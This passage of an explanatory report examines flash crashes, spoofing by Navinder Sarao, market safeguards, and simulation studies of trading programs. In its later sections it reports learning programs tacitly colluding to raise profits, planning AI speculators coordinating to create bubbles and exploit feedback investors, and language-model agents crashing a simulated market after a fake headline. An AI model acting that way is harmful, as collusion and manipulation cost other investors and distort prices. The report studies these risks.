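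The same study settled a narrower dispute about the fund company's program. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the program had only posted offers and waited for buyers, and so could not have pushed the price down by accepting lower and lower bids. Menkveld and Yueshen obtained the program's trades and found that half of its orders were limit orders, which state a price, and half were market orders, so the program was more aggressive than Nanex believed.

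### Warning signs in the order flow

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that the danger was visible well before 2:32. A firm that offers both to buy and to sell loses money when the people who accept its offers know more than it does. If most orders suddenly come from one side, the firm may suspect this and withdraw its offers. Easley and his co-authors called such one-sided flows toxic and proposed a measure of them, VPIN.

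VPIN divides trading into blocks of equal volume instead of equal time, so that it updates faster when trading is busy. For each block, the method estimates how many contracts sellers initiated and how many buyers initiated, then divides the difference by the block's total. If sellers initiated 80 of 100 contracts and buyers initiated 20, the result is 60%. VPIN is the average of these results over the most recent blocks, usually 50. Easley and his co-authors found abnormally high values in the hours before the crash. They concluded that liquidity providers had good reason to leave and that regulators could have foreseen trouble.

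Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko rejected this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They calculated that the measure reached its record high only after the crash. They also found that it predicted short-run price swings poorly, and that its limited success came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume.

The method's weak point is how it estimates which side initiated trades. The version that Easley and his co-authors published in 2012 splits the volume in each short interval into purchases and sales according to how far the price moved compared with a typical move, without looking at individual trades. Suppose buyers and sellers each initiate trades in 500 contracts in a minute, and the price falls by 1.645 times its usual variation. The formula then labels 950 contracts as sales and 50 as purchases, an imbalance of 90% when the true one was zero. A large price move will therefore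 register as toxic order flow even when orders were balanced, so the measure partly reflects a disturbance that has already started.

Easley and his co-authors published a reply defending their measure, but the two teams did not reach agreement. Their dispute matters less for the question of structural risk than its intensity suggests, because official figures on waiting orders show that buyers had been leaving for hours before the crash. The teams disagree about whether anyone could have turned such signs into a reliable warning, and on that point the critics have the stronger case.

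### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

When the official report appeared in 2010, an analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* took it to mean there had been no manipulation. On 21 April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis on his own account from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. The US Department of Justice accused him of fraud and market manipulation, and the CFTC sued him.

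The CFTC accused Sarao of spoofing, which means posting orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. According to its complaint, he had adapted a standard trading program to post four to six very large sell offers at once, each at a slightly different price. The program moved the offers with the market, keeping them at least three or four price steps from the best offer, close enough for other traders to see but far enough away that hardly anyone would accept them. Other traders and their programs would take the offers as a sign of heavy selling to come, and the price would slip. Sarao could then profit from real trades timed to these movements.

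The CFTC alleged that on 6 May he ran this program for over two hours before the crash and kept close to $200 million of sell orders on the order book. According to the criminal complaint, these made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders and were changed more than 19,000 times. He made about $879,000 that day. The authorities alleged that his orders added to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, which was one of the conditions that led to the crash, but they did not claim that he caused it alone.

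The timing counts against even that claim. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at about 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began, so the book held none of his fake offers while the price collapsed. The orders could have contributed only if their effect lasted after they were cancelled, for example because they had already discouraged buyers. The CFTC also alleged that he used the program on more than 400 days between 2010 and 2015. None of the other days saw anything like the crash of 6 May, so his orders were not sufficient to cause one, though the same is true of large sales by fund companies.

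In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin tested the accusation against Sarao using millisecond data on the whole order book, including orders that never led to a trade. They judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. The data were consistent with the official explanation that a large sale, carried out in a particularly disruptive way, hit a market in poor condition. They also built a simulation in which such a sale produces a flash crash without any manipulation. The simulation shows only that the official explanation is possible.

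Aldrich and his co-authors also found previously unreported irregularities in the data feeds that supply prices to traders. These began and ended at almost the same times as the crash. If some firms were acting on faulty prices, their fear of bad data was well founded. Aldrich and his co-authors could not determine what caused the irregularities, so an ordinary accident, such as an equipment fault, may have played a part.

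Sarao lost his fight against extradition and pleaded guilty in Chicago in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He agreed to give up nearly $13 million in gains, and the CFTC imposed a penalty of about $26 million and a permanent trading ban. The plea did not settle what caused the crash, because neither offence depends on whether prices collapsed. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British prison and a year of home confinement.

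### Whether anyone was at fault

The Sarao case showed that one participant did wrong on 6 May by deceiving the others for hours, for profit. On 1 October 2010, when the public knew nothing about Sarao, Chilton said there was "no one culprit". His wording can still be defended, because someone can have misbehaved without being solely responsible for the crash.

The case also shows a limit in the evidence behind the early verdict. Kirilenko and colleagues worked from records of completed trades and state that they could not observe orders that did not execute. Spoofing consists almost entirely of such orders, so a trader could account for a quarter of the visible sell side of the order book and barely appear in their data. This does not affect their findings about who bought and sold, but failing to find a culprit in such records is weak evidence that there was none. Researchers who had the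 full order book could say something definite about Sarao.

The crash's value as evidence of structural risk depends on how much Sarao contributed to it. If the market would not have collapsed without him, the crash was partly a case of misuse, and catching spoofers would be a large part of the remedy. The evidence from the order book is against this. Without Sarao, the market would probably have been slightly calmer but faced the same sale, with the same thin supply of buyers and the same programs set to withdraw.

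Sarao's method depended on the structure of the market. Fake orders are profitable only if other traders respond to them, and programs that respond instantly by fixed rules are easier to manipulate than people who might grow suspicious. Like the Amazon merchants who raise their prices at night because they know how a rival's program will follow, Sarao exploited predictable programs, but he did so through illegal deception.

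The fund company's share of the blame is smaller, since it deceived nobody. It could have set a minimum price, which might have prevented this crash, because the market was visibly under strain that day. Later crashes began without this company. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that in simulated markets, 400 language-model agents that sell as prices fall deepen a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

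## Later crashes and what safeguards changed

Prices have plunged or jumped and then largely reversed several times since 2010, and the table lists five such episodes. The bond figures come from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the staffs of five American agencies. The sterling figures come from *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), which central bankers wrote for the Bank for International Settlements. SEC staff compiled the 2015 figures in a research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

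| Date | Market | Largest move | How it unfolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | US shares | S&P 500 down about 0.9% | Fell and recovered within minutes |
| 15 October 2014 | US Treasury bonds | Ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points | Fell and rebounded within 12 minutes |
| 24 August 2015 | US shares and funds | SPY 7.8% below the previous close | Hit its low by 9:35, five minutes after the opening, and passed its opening price by 9:40 |
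| 7 October 2016 | Pound against the dollar | Down about 9% | Hit its low in under 40 seconds, then settled 2.2% down within 13 minutes |
| 10 October 2025 | Cryptocurrencies | Bitcoin down more than 10% | Fell over several hours and recovered only in part |

A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the 2014 episode was a sudden jump in prices, sometimes called a flash rally.

### What set prices moving

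The 2013 fall began after hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value and regained it once the agency denied the story. Many commentators blamed programs that trade on headlines. The speed of the fall makes that plausible, but nobody has established how much of the selling came from them. People also sell on false news. Wang and Saxena cite a fake press release in 2000 that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

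The 2014 episode had no such trigger. The only notable news that morning was a slightly weak retail sales report at 8:30, and the sharpest moves began more than an hour later. The ten-year yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points that day. It had moved further on only three days since 1998, each after a major policy announcement. The agencies' staffs found no single cause, but they did find that investors who had bet on higher interest rates were closing those bets in the weeks before and on the day itself, which pushed yields down. Firms' net holdings changed only modestly during the 12 minutes, however, so a change of mind among investors cannot explain the fall and rebound.

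The pound began to fall ten seconds before the Financial Times published an article, at 00:07:13 British time, about the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations. The article therefore could not have triggered the fall, although early reports blamed it. By the time it appeared, most of the £252 million sold in eight seconds on one of the main trading platforms had already changed hands.

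The BIS group attributes much of the later selling to options. A dealer that has sold customers the right to sell pounds at a fixed price loses money as the pound falls, so it sells pounds itself to limit the loss. The further the pound falls, the more the dealer has to sell. Using records from 12 large banks, the Bank of England estimated that this hedging, together with customers' stop-loss orders, could have required sales of about £3.5 billion between the highest and lowest prices. Total trading on the two platforms the group studied was just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around the crash. Dealers probably did not make all these sales, but the estimated selling levels off at about the price where the pound stopped falling, which supports the explanation. Like the fund company's 9% rule in 2010, this kind of hedging makes a trader sell in response to market movements, whatever the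 trader thinks the asset is worth.

Cryptocurrency exchanges build a similar loop into their rules. If a trader puts up $10 to hold $100 of Bitcoin, a 10% fall would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange's program sells the position before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price and brings other traders closer to forced sales of their own. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of such positions within a day, according to a widely cited count by the data firm CoinGlass. There appears to be no official reconstruction of the event. The tariff threat was real news, which may be why prices recovered only in part, so the episode was partly an ordinary fall and partly a flash crash.

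### Traders who stepped back

In the hour before the Treasury market's sharpest moves, the value of waiting orders fell steeply even though trading was heavy. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and mostly use fast automated programs, accounted for more than half of the volume that day, and their share rose during the 12 minutes of the sharpest moves. They also accounted for most of the reduction in waiting orders. But they helped to keep the market going by continuing to offer to buy and sell at prices close together, while the banks widened the gap between their prices and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale.

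The pound had less protection because the crash came just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. Automated market makers first quoted less generous prices, then stopped quoting when their losses reached a limit or their price data looked wrong. These interruptions lasted two to 30 minutes, and many firms needed a person to restart the program. By 00:07:34, several platforms had no offers to buy pounds left. In his 2017 speech *Market Functioning*, Chris Salmon, then the Bank of England's executive director for markets, described both human and automated traders pulling back from unexpected volatility. Some of the staff on duty had little experience of trading the pound and could take only small risks.

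Many institutions told the BIS group that they were content to have withdrawn, although they could have bought pounds very cheaply. The group warned that firms might respond to the crash by making their systems even quicker to withdraw, which could be sensible for each firm but bad for the market as a whole. The US stock market had the same problem in 2010.

It is harder to establish whether automation made such days more common. The BIS group lists several other sudden currency moves, including an 8% fall in the South African rand in ten minutes in January 2016 and a 10% fall in the New Zealand dollar against the yen in two minutes in August 2015. The group sees flash events spreading to more fast electronic markets, including some whose size used to protect them. But it also notes that prices jumped and buyers vanished in older markets where people traded by hand or by telephone. The 2010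 crash was clearly not unique, but these cases do not provide a comparison with similar markets run by people, which would be needed to support the claim that AI shifted the equilibrium.

The Treasury report considered whether better trading conditions on most days come with a greater risk of rare, severe disturbances. If so, counting crashes alone would exaggerate the harm from automation, because investors also save money on ordinary days. The gap between buying and selling prices in the Treasury market had stayed very narrow by historical standards.

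### Counting very small crashes

Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes too brief for people to notice. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, or more than ten per trading day. They argued that markets had entered a phase in which only machines traded at these speeds, and that crashes occur when many programs crowd into the same few strategies.

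Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, instead blamed market rules for these crashes. American shares trade on many exchanges at once, and the rules protect only the best price on each. A trader can use an intermarket sweep order to take offers at several prices on one exchange without waiting for the others. One large order can then use up the few offers on that exchange and move the last traded price sharply, even though plenty of offers remain on other exchanges. Changing the order rules would address crashes of this type, whoever sends the orders.

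The speed and number of these events don't identify who was trading, but *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used data that marked the trades of high-frequency firms. On average, these firms traded against extreme moves in single shares, which helped to absorb them, and the researchers found little evidence that the firms caused the moves. When several shares moved sharply at once, however, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. They may therefore help in most small crashes but be unreliable in a large one, which fits their behaviour on 6 May 2010.

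### Knight Capital and checks on orders

Automated trading can also cause large losses without a crash of this type. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight computers that sent its orders. The eighth still held an old function the company no longer used, and the new orders activated it. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares. Some share prices moved sharply, but Knight and its shareholders bore most of the loss.

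This was an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. One firm could have prevented it by checking its installation or stopping its system sooner, and the loss did not depend on other traders' programs interacting in any unusual way.

In November 2010, the SEC had already adopted a rule to prevent such errors. The market access rule requires brokers to run automatic checks on the size, price and total value of orders before sending them to an exchange. Knight's checks did not stop the faulty orders, and in 2013 the firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. The rule targets orders that a firm did not intend or cannot afford. It would probably have done little about the fund company's sale in 2010, because the company intended the sale and had the shares to justify it, and its program split the sale into many small orders.

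### Price bands and halts

Other safeguards apply across the market. In 2013 American exchanges began to use price bands for single shares, called limit up-limit down. The exchanges reject trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes, with a usual limit of 5% for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. Exchanges also halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%. After a 20% fall, they stop trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

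Halts can also affect trading before they are triggered. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues showed in a theoretical model that prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. In an extreme example, China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after its market reached the final threshold on two of the first four trading days.

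Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), writing for the fund manager BlackRock, called 24 August 2015 the first real opportunity to assess the reforms that followed the 2010 crash. Falling prices overseas had unsettled investors before American trading began at 9:30. In the opening minutes, waiting orders were more than 70% below normal for the largest companies' shares and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds. Trading was far heavier than usual. Shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close within 15 minutes.

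The market-wide halt did not start, partly because of how the S&P 500 index is calculated. The index provider used prices only from each company's main listing exchange. The New York Stock Exchange, which opens some shares by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. It therefore showed a fall of 5.2%, while SPY's holdings were down as much as 8% at current prices. An index based on current prices would have passed the 7% threshold for a halt. A halt might not have helped, though, since prices were rebounding within ten minutes.

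Price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Of those pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. About 80% of such products had no pauses. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, which is difficult when either the fund or those shares have stopped trading. One financial adviser had placed stop-loss orders to sell his clients' funds after a 15% fall, but the orders went through at losses of about 30%.

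Three funds that hold the same shares were disrupted to very different degrees. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), by researchers at the consulting firm Cornerstone, compared SPY with similar funds from Vanguard and iShares. SPY and the Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the E-mini's price, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times normal. The iShares fund strayed far from the E-mini's price, and exchanges paused it twice. Between the pauses, its gap was more than 250 times its average. Options on the paused funds also went longer without firm offers to buy or sell, even after the researchers excluded the pauses.

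These comparisons do not show that the pauses caused the trouble, because exchanges pause funds that are already in difficulty. The researchers described their work as exploratory and suggested examining the options market just before each pause, because a pause probably protects investors less if the market was still working well.

The pound's crash raised a similar problem. At 00:07:15 an automatic rule paused sterling futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for ten seconds. Fourteen seconds later the futures hit their daily price limit, below which they could not trade on the exchange. The pound kept falling elsewhere, from about $1.24 at the first pause to $1.1491 on another platform at 00:07:41. The futures price had still not recovered by 00:09:29, so the exchange halted trading for two minutes. Some automated market makers used the exchange's prices as a guide and its contracts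 to offset their risk, so losing access to both may have made them withdraw. The BIS group could not separate the effect of this lost access from the effect of the price fall itself.

In 2010, the same exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds just before prices recovered. The outcomes probably differed partly because the E-mini was the most heavily traded American share-index product, whereas the exchange handled only an estimated 5–10% of sterling trading in normal times. The main sterling platforms had no pauses, so most traders could keep trading after the futures stopped. The BIS group suspects that partial halts worsened both the 2015 and 2016 episodes.

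A halt also has to start in time. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market of language-model agents, the price-band pause for large shares did not start in any of 300 runs with a false headline. The crash disappeared when the researchers added either an automatic order freeze that did not wait for the model or loss limits that the model could not override. Both controls apply to individual traders, so they work only if enough firms adopt them.

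### The fall of 5 November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 4.36% and the Nasdaq Composite 5.52%, the Nasdaq's largest daily fall in 19 months. In The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months on fears of AI regulations*, analysts linked the fall to the Democrats' victories in the congressional elections two days earlier. Investors feared that stricter rules and opposition to data centres would slow the construction that had lifted technology shares. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost more than 9%. According to IBTimes UK's *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points and Nasdaq Enters Correction*, other investors doubted whether spending on AI would pay off, a worry that had been lowering share prices for more than a month.

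The fall was larger than many flash crashes, but it followed news that could affect company values, and prices did not recover within minutes or hours. Later in November, the Nasdaq 100 index lost another 5.6% in a day, according to Mint's *Nasdaq 100 sinks 5.6% in worst week since Covid*. AI mattered to the fall mainly because investors were revaluing AI businesses.

No known official account gives automated trading a role in the fall, and these press reports do not attribute the decline to it either. One strategist quoted by IBTimes UK warned that forced sales by investors who had borrowed to buy shares could deepen the decline. Automated selling may have added to the fall, as it can on any day of heavy trading, but measuring how much would require account-level records like those investigators used for the 2010 crash.

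## Simulated markets with learning traders

Several research teams have put programs that learn from experience into simulated financial markets. These programs can reduce competition, as pricing programs do, or start a rush to sell.

### Two traders who know what an asset is worth

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends a standard model of trading on inside knowledge. In each period a new asset goes on sale, such as an option about to expire, and pays out its value at the end of the period. The value varies around an average of 1. Two speculators know the value in advance and decide how much to buy or sell. A noise trader buys or sells at random. A third group, such as pension funds or people who trade on price charts, ignores news about the value, buying when the price is below 1 and selling when it is above. A market maker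 sees only the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, and sets the price to limit both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

In the baseline market, the investors who ignore news sell 500 units for each increase of 1 in the price, so each unit a speculator buys raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the value is 2 and the noise trader does not trade. The model's formulas then give these outcomes.

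| Speculators' orders | Price | Speculator 1's profit | Speculator 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy 167 | 1.67 | 56 | 56 |
| Speculator 1 buys 188, speculator 2 buys 125 | 1.63 | 70 | 47 |
| Both buy 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The first row shows the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and the last shows what a cartel would choose. This is the two-seller pricing problem with small orders in place of high prices. Speculators who place small orders also leave the price further from the true value, so other investors learn less from it.

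Dou and colleagues replaced both speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program took as input the current value and the previous period's price and value, and chose among 15 order sizes, so its Q-table had 46,500 cells. They ran 1,000 sessions for each market, continuing until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the market. At one period per second, 20 million periods would take about eight months.

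When there was little noise trading, the programs reached an average profit gain of about 0.75. This put their profits only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5% more than competing speculators.

### Punishment triggered by prices

The speculators cannot see each other's orders, so any punishment has to depend on the price. If the asset was worth 2 last period, a price rise to 1.58 means both speculators probably held back, while a rise to 1.67 means at least one of them probably didn't. Green and Porter's model of price wars under uncertain demand, which Calvano and colleagues also used, works on the same principle.

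To look for such punishment, Dou and colleagues waited until the programs had settled and then added an unexpected order to the noise trader's. An order of about 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on later periods. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and a weaker reaction followed one period later. The theory of trigger strategies predicts this pattern, with no response to small disturbances and about the same response to all larger ones. The pattern also means that the programs sometimes start a price war over a random trade that neither of them made.

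The researchers then removed the previous price from the information the programs could use, and the profit gain fell to zero. This is stronger evidence than the forced order alone, because it shows that the high profits depended on the programs having access to the previous price.

According to Dou and colleagues, the programs first learn to place large orders, which do well against a rival that is choosing at random. Once both place large orders, profits drop and the estimates for those orders gradually fall. The programs then learn that small orders do better after moderate price movements. Small orders keep price movements moderate, so the same situation recurs. After a strong price movement, large orders remain the best choice in the table, and they act as the punishment even though no program worked out that its rival would retaliate.

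Dou and colleagues tested whether either program could gain by slightly changing its strategy and found that the outcome was approximately a Nash equilibrium. Such tests could miss the longer, planned deviations that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable against pricing programs. The two programs also learned together in one market, whereas rival hedge funds would train theirs separately. Separate training at first disrupted collusion among Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs.

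### Strategies discarded too early

With more noise trading, speculators can infer little about each other's trades from prices, so punishment breaks down. Dou and colleagues proved that no collusive Nash equilibrium based on price triggers exists when noise is high enough. Profits in the simulations stayed high anyway, for a different reason.

Suppose the noise trader's orders have a standard deviation of 100, the value is 2, and the noise trader buys 200 units in one period. This pushes the price up by another 0.40. A speculator that bought 167 units alongside an equally aggressive rival loses 11. If both had bought 125, each would have earned 12.5. Large orders are therefore more likely to lose money, even when they are the better choice on average.

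After an unlucky loss, the program avoids that order size, so it rarely gathers the experience that would correct its low estimate. After a lucky profit it repeats the order, which brings the inflated estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and over time the programs drop large orders from consideration, behaving as if they were risk-averse. Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning" and nickname the two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Like the coupling of memoryless pricing programs, over-pruning produces high profits without any threat, but it comes from random losses rather than from programs learning in step.

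When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single period in a noisy market, its profit rose and its rival's fell. The rival did not respond, and the first program returned to its old order in the next period. So each program was giving up profit it could have earned safely.

The two routes also respond differently to changes in the market. When speculators put more weight on the future, the profit gain rises under punishment but barely changes under the learning bias. More noise weakens punishment but strengthens the bias, so the profit gain falls and then rises as noise increases. Punishment dominated when the standard deviation of the noise trader's orders was below about 3, and the bias dominated above about 20. Increasing the number of speculators from two to nine eventually reduced the profit gain in both cases.

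Whether both outcomes count as collusion depends partly on the definition. Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if profits exceed the competitive level and each speculator could gain in the short run by deviating in a way that hurts the other. They acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not count the learning bias. The columnist Aaron Brown rejects the word altogether in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), objecting that collusion means having a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves deny any "agreement, communication, or intent". His objection has force in law, but tacit collusion in the economists' sense needs no agreement, though even that term is a stretch for the learning bias.

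### Who pays, and what prices reveal

Speculators can profit only if somebody else loses. The table gives average results per period in four simulated markets. The first column shows how many units investors who ignore news trade when the price moves by 1.

| Investors who ignore news | Standard deviation of noise orders | Each speculator | All investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
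| 500 | 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 500 | 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 500 | 250 | +54.5 | +16 | about −125 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Punishment kept profits high only in the first market. The market maker roughly broke even in all four. Most of the other investors' losses would occur even without collusion, because only the speculators know the asset's value. By the model's formulas, competing speculators would take about 98 per period from the other investors in the first market, so collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

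The damage to prices is proportionally larger. When the value is 2 and both speculators hold back enough for a profit gain of 0.75, each buys about 146 units and the price reaches 1.58, compared with 1.67 under competition. The pricing error rises by about a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.42. Dou and colleagues found that more collusion, by either route, went with lower liquidity and less informative prices. People who never trade can also be affected if they rely on market prices to judge what something is worth.

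A rule against one route to collusion may strengthen the other. Limiting a program's memory would make it harder for the program to detect and punish a rival, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs may discard aggressive strategies even more readily.

### Speculators that plan ahead

The speculators in this model cannot create a bubble, because each asset expires at the end of its period and nobody can buy it to resell at a higher price in the next one. The investors who ignore news also dampen price movements by trading against them.

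Two 2026 papers by Dou and his co-authors change these conditions. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, the first studies reinforcement-learning arbitrageurs that receive imprecise signals about an asset's value. In some markets the arbitrageurs fail to coordinate, which keeps prices stable, but in others they learn to ride a bubble together, which destabilises prices.

In the second paper, the speculators have a planning module that lets them consider a sequence of trades before making the first. A plain Q-learning program has to find a profitable sequence by experimenting. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, people or programs that buy because prices have risen and sell because prices have fallen. Aldridge and Krawciw report that the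 planning speculators create bubbles and exploit them when this feedback trading is strong.

In this invented example, speculators profit only if other investors react to the rising price. Suppose an asset is worth 100, and each unit bought raises its price by 0.01 while each unit sold lowers it by 0.01. Speculators buy 200 units at an average price of 101 and push the price to 102. If nobody reacts, they sell the units at an average of 101 and gain nothing. Now suppose feedback investors buy 50 units for every point the price has risen. They buy 100 units, which takes the price to 103. The speculators sell at an average of 102 and make a profit of 200, while the feedback investors are left with 100 units that cost them an average of 102.5 each. If a round trip costs the speculators 0.50 per unit, they profit only when feedback investors buy more than 25 units per point.

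Coordination also matters, because a speculator that sells early takes the profit and lowers the price for the rest. Planning lets speculators accept a cost now to profit from how others will react later, which works only if enough of the others follow price movements. Planning alone therefore does not produce bubbles. Real markets contain traders who follow prices, including the dealers who hedged their options during the pound's crash in 2016. But feedback investors who kept losing money this way might stop following prices, in which case a simulation that keeps their behaviour fixed would overstate how long the speculators could profit.

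### Runs on an investment fund

Unlike bubbles and price wars, a run on a fund requires no trading, only a group of investors who each decide whether to withdraw their money. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested how two types of AI make this decision.

Their fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them can redeem early and receive 1, while the other 20 always stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W investors redeem, each remaining investor later receives

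(50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. With θ at 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody redeems. If the other 29 all redeem, staying pays only 0.79. The two choices pay the same when exactly 20 others redeem, so the best decision depends on what each investor expects the others to do.

Whatever the others do, redeeming is best when θ is below 0.5 and staying is best when θ is above about 0.76. In between, there are two equilibria, one in which all 30 redeem and one in which all 30 stay. Redemptions in this range are inefficient because everyone would be better off if everyone stayed.

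Anand and colleagues ran this game at 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1. In one version, 30 Q-learning programs played 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. In the other, 30 language-model agents each made a single decision. Each agent was a separate call to DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions that included the payoff formula. The researchers ran this version three times with the model's randomness set to its minimum.

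Both types behaved as theory predicts at the extremes, with all agents redeeming when θ was low and staying when it was high. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs all switched together from redeeming to staying at one sharp threshold, while some language-model agents redeemed and others stayed. The researchers used another model to analyse the agents' written reasoning and found that identical agents had formed different but internally consistent beliefs about what the others would do.

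The researchers argue that this disagreement shows real strategic behaviour, because an agent that merely recalled a textbook solution would not produce partial redemptions. The argument isn't conclusive, because the agents' written reasoning may not have determined their choices, much as many pricing agents wrote about price wars they never started.

The researchers then made the fund risky, so that an investor who stays gets the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is the same, so investors who care only about averages should not act differently. The language-model agents worked out the expected value and hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learning programs redeemed far too often, even in markets so strong that a full run is not an equilibrium.

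The cause is a learning error that Anand and colleagues compare with over-pruning. When θ is 0.8, staying pays 1.60 on average if nobody else redeems. The programs move their estimates 10% of the way to each new result, so five defaults in a row cut an estimate of 1.60 to 0.94, below the sure payment of 1 from redeeming. Once many programs have begun to redeem, fewer defaults are enough. If the other 29 redeem, staying pays only 1.05 on average, and one default cuts an estimate of 1.05 to 0.94. A program that redeems gets no information about what staying would have earned, except when it experiments, which it does less and less. The run can therefore continue even though each investor would do better on average by staying.

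In a third version, investors did not know θ and received slightly different private signals of it. Theory then predicts a single threshold of about 0.57 for this fund. The language-model agents came close to it because the signals led them to similar beliefs about one another. The Q-learning programs leaned towards redeeming and settled into lasting partial withdrawals. The language-model agents were therefore easier to predict when each had only a rough idea of the state of the economy than when they all knew it exactly.

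The Q-learning result is the clearer example of a stable outcome that depends on automation, though it may not be an equilibrium in the strict sense, because one program could gain by staying in the fund. The language-model results come from one model and very few trials. Anand and colleagues compared both types of program with theory, not with people playing the same game. People sometimes run on sound funds too, so the experiment cannot show that AI makes runs more likely.

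### The simulated crash with 400 agents

The figures for a crash that deepens from 9.2% to 17.3% come from Wang and Saxena's own experiment. They first tested how three language models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) traded a single position in a stock. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded according to the decisions they had measured.

All three models sold the entire position after one fake headline, and did the same when shown the false press release about Emulex from 2000. With 400 such agents in the simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

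Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010, then added 400 agents whose model sells as prices fall. The crash deepened without a false headline or an attacker. A model that reacts differently to falling prices might not have the same effect, so the result is about one trading habit that many agents share.

The effect of 400 agents depends on the size of their positions and of the simulated market, so the number can't be applied directly to a real exchange. The agents also reproduced choices that the models had made in a separate test, so the experiment leaves out any new reasoning a model might do during a crash. It is therefore better evidence about what happens when many identical sellers act at once than about how often they would do so.

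These agents moved together, whereas the language-model agents in the fund experiment disagreed. A bad-news headline gives every reader a reason to sell, but the fund investors had to guess what others would do, and nothing in their instructions favoured one guess. Other research that Wang and Saxena cite suggests that shared information is a lasting problem. Ross and colleagues found that language-model traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and that more capable models acted more alike. In another study, ten forecasting agents in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

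Shared trading strategies caused trouble before language models existed. Aldridge and Krawciw point to August 2007, when one or more large quantitative funds had to sell quickly. Their sales moved prices against many similar funds that had no formal connection to them. Copying a published trading agent could make such overlaps more common, because the copies may share a model and a news feed as well as a strategy.

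### Supervisors' warnings and actual use

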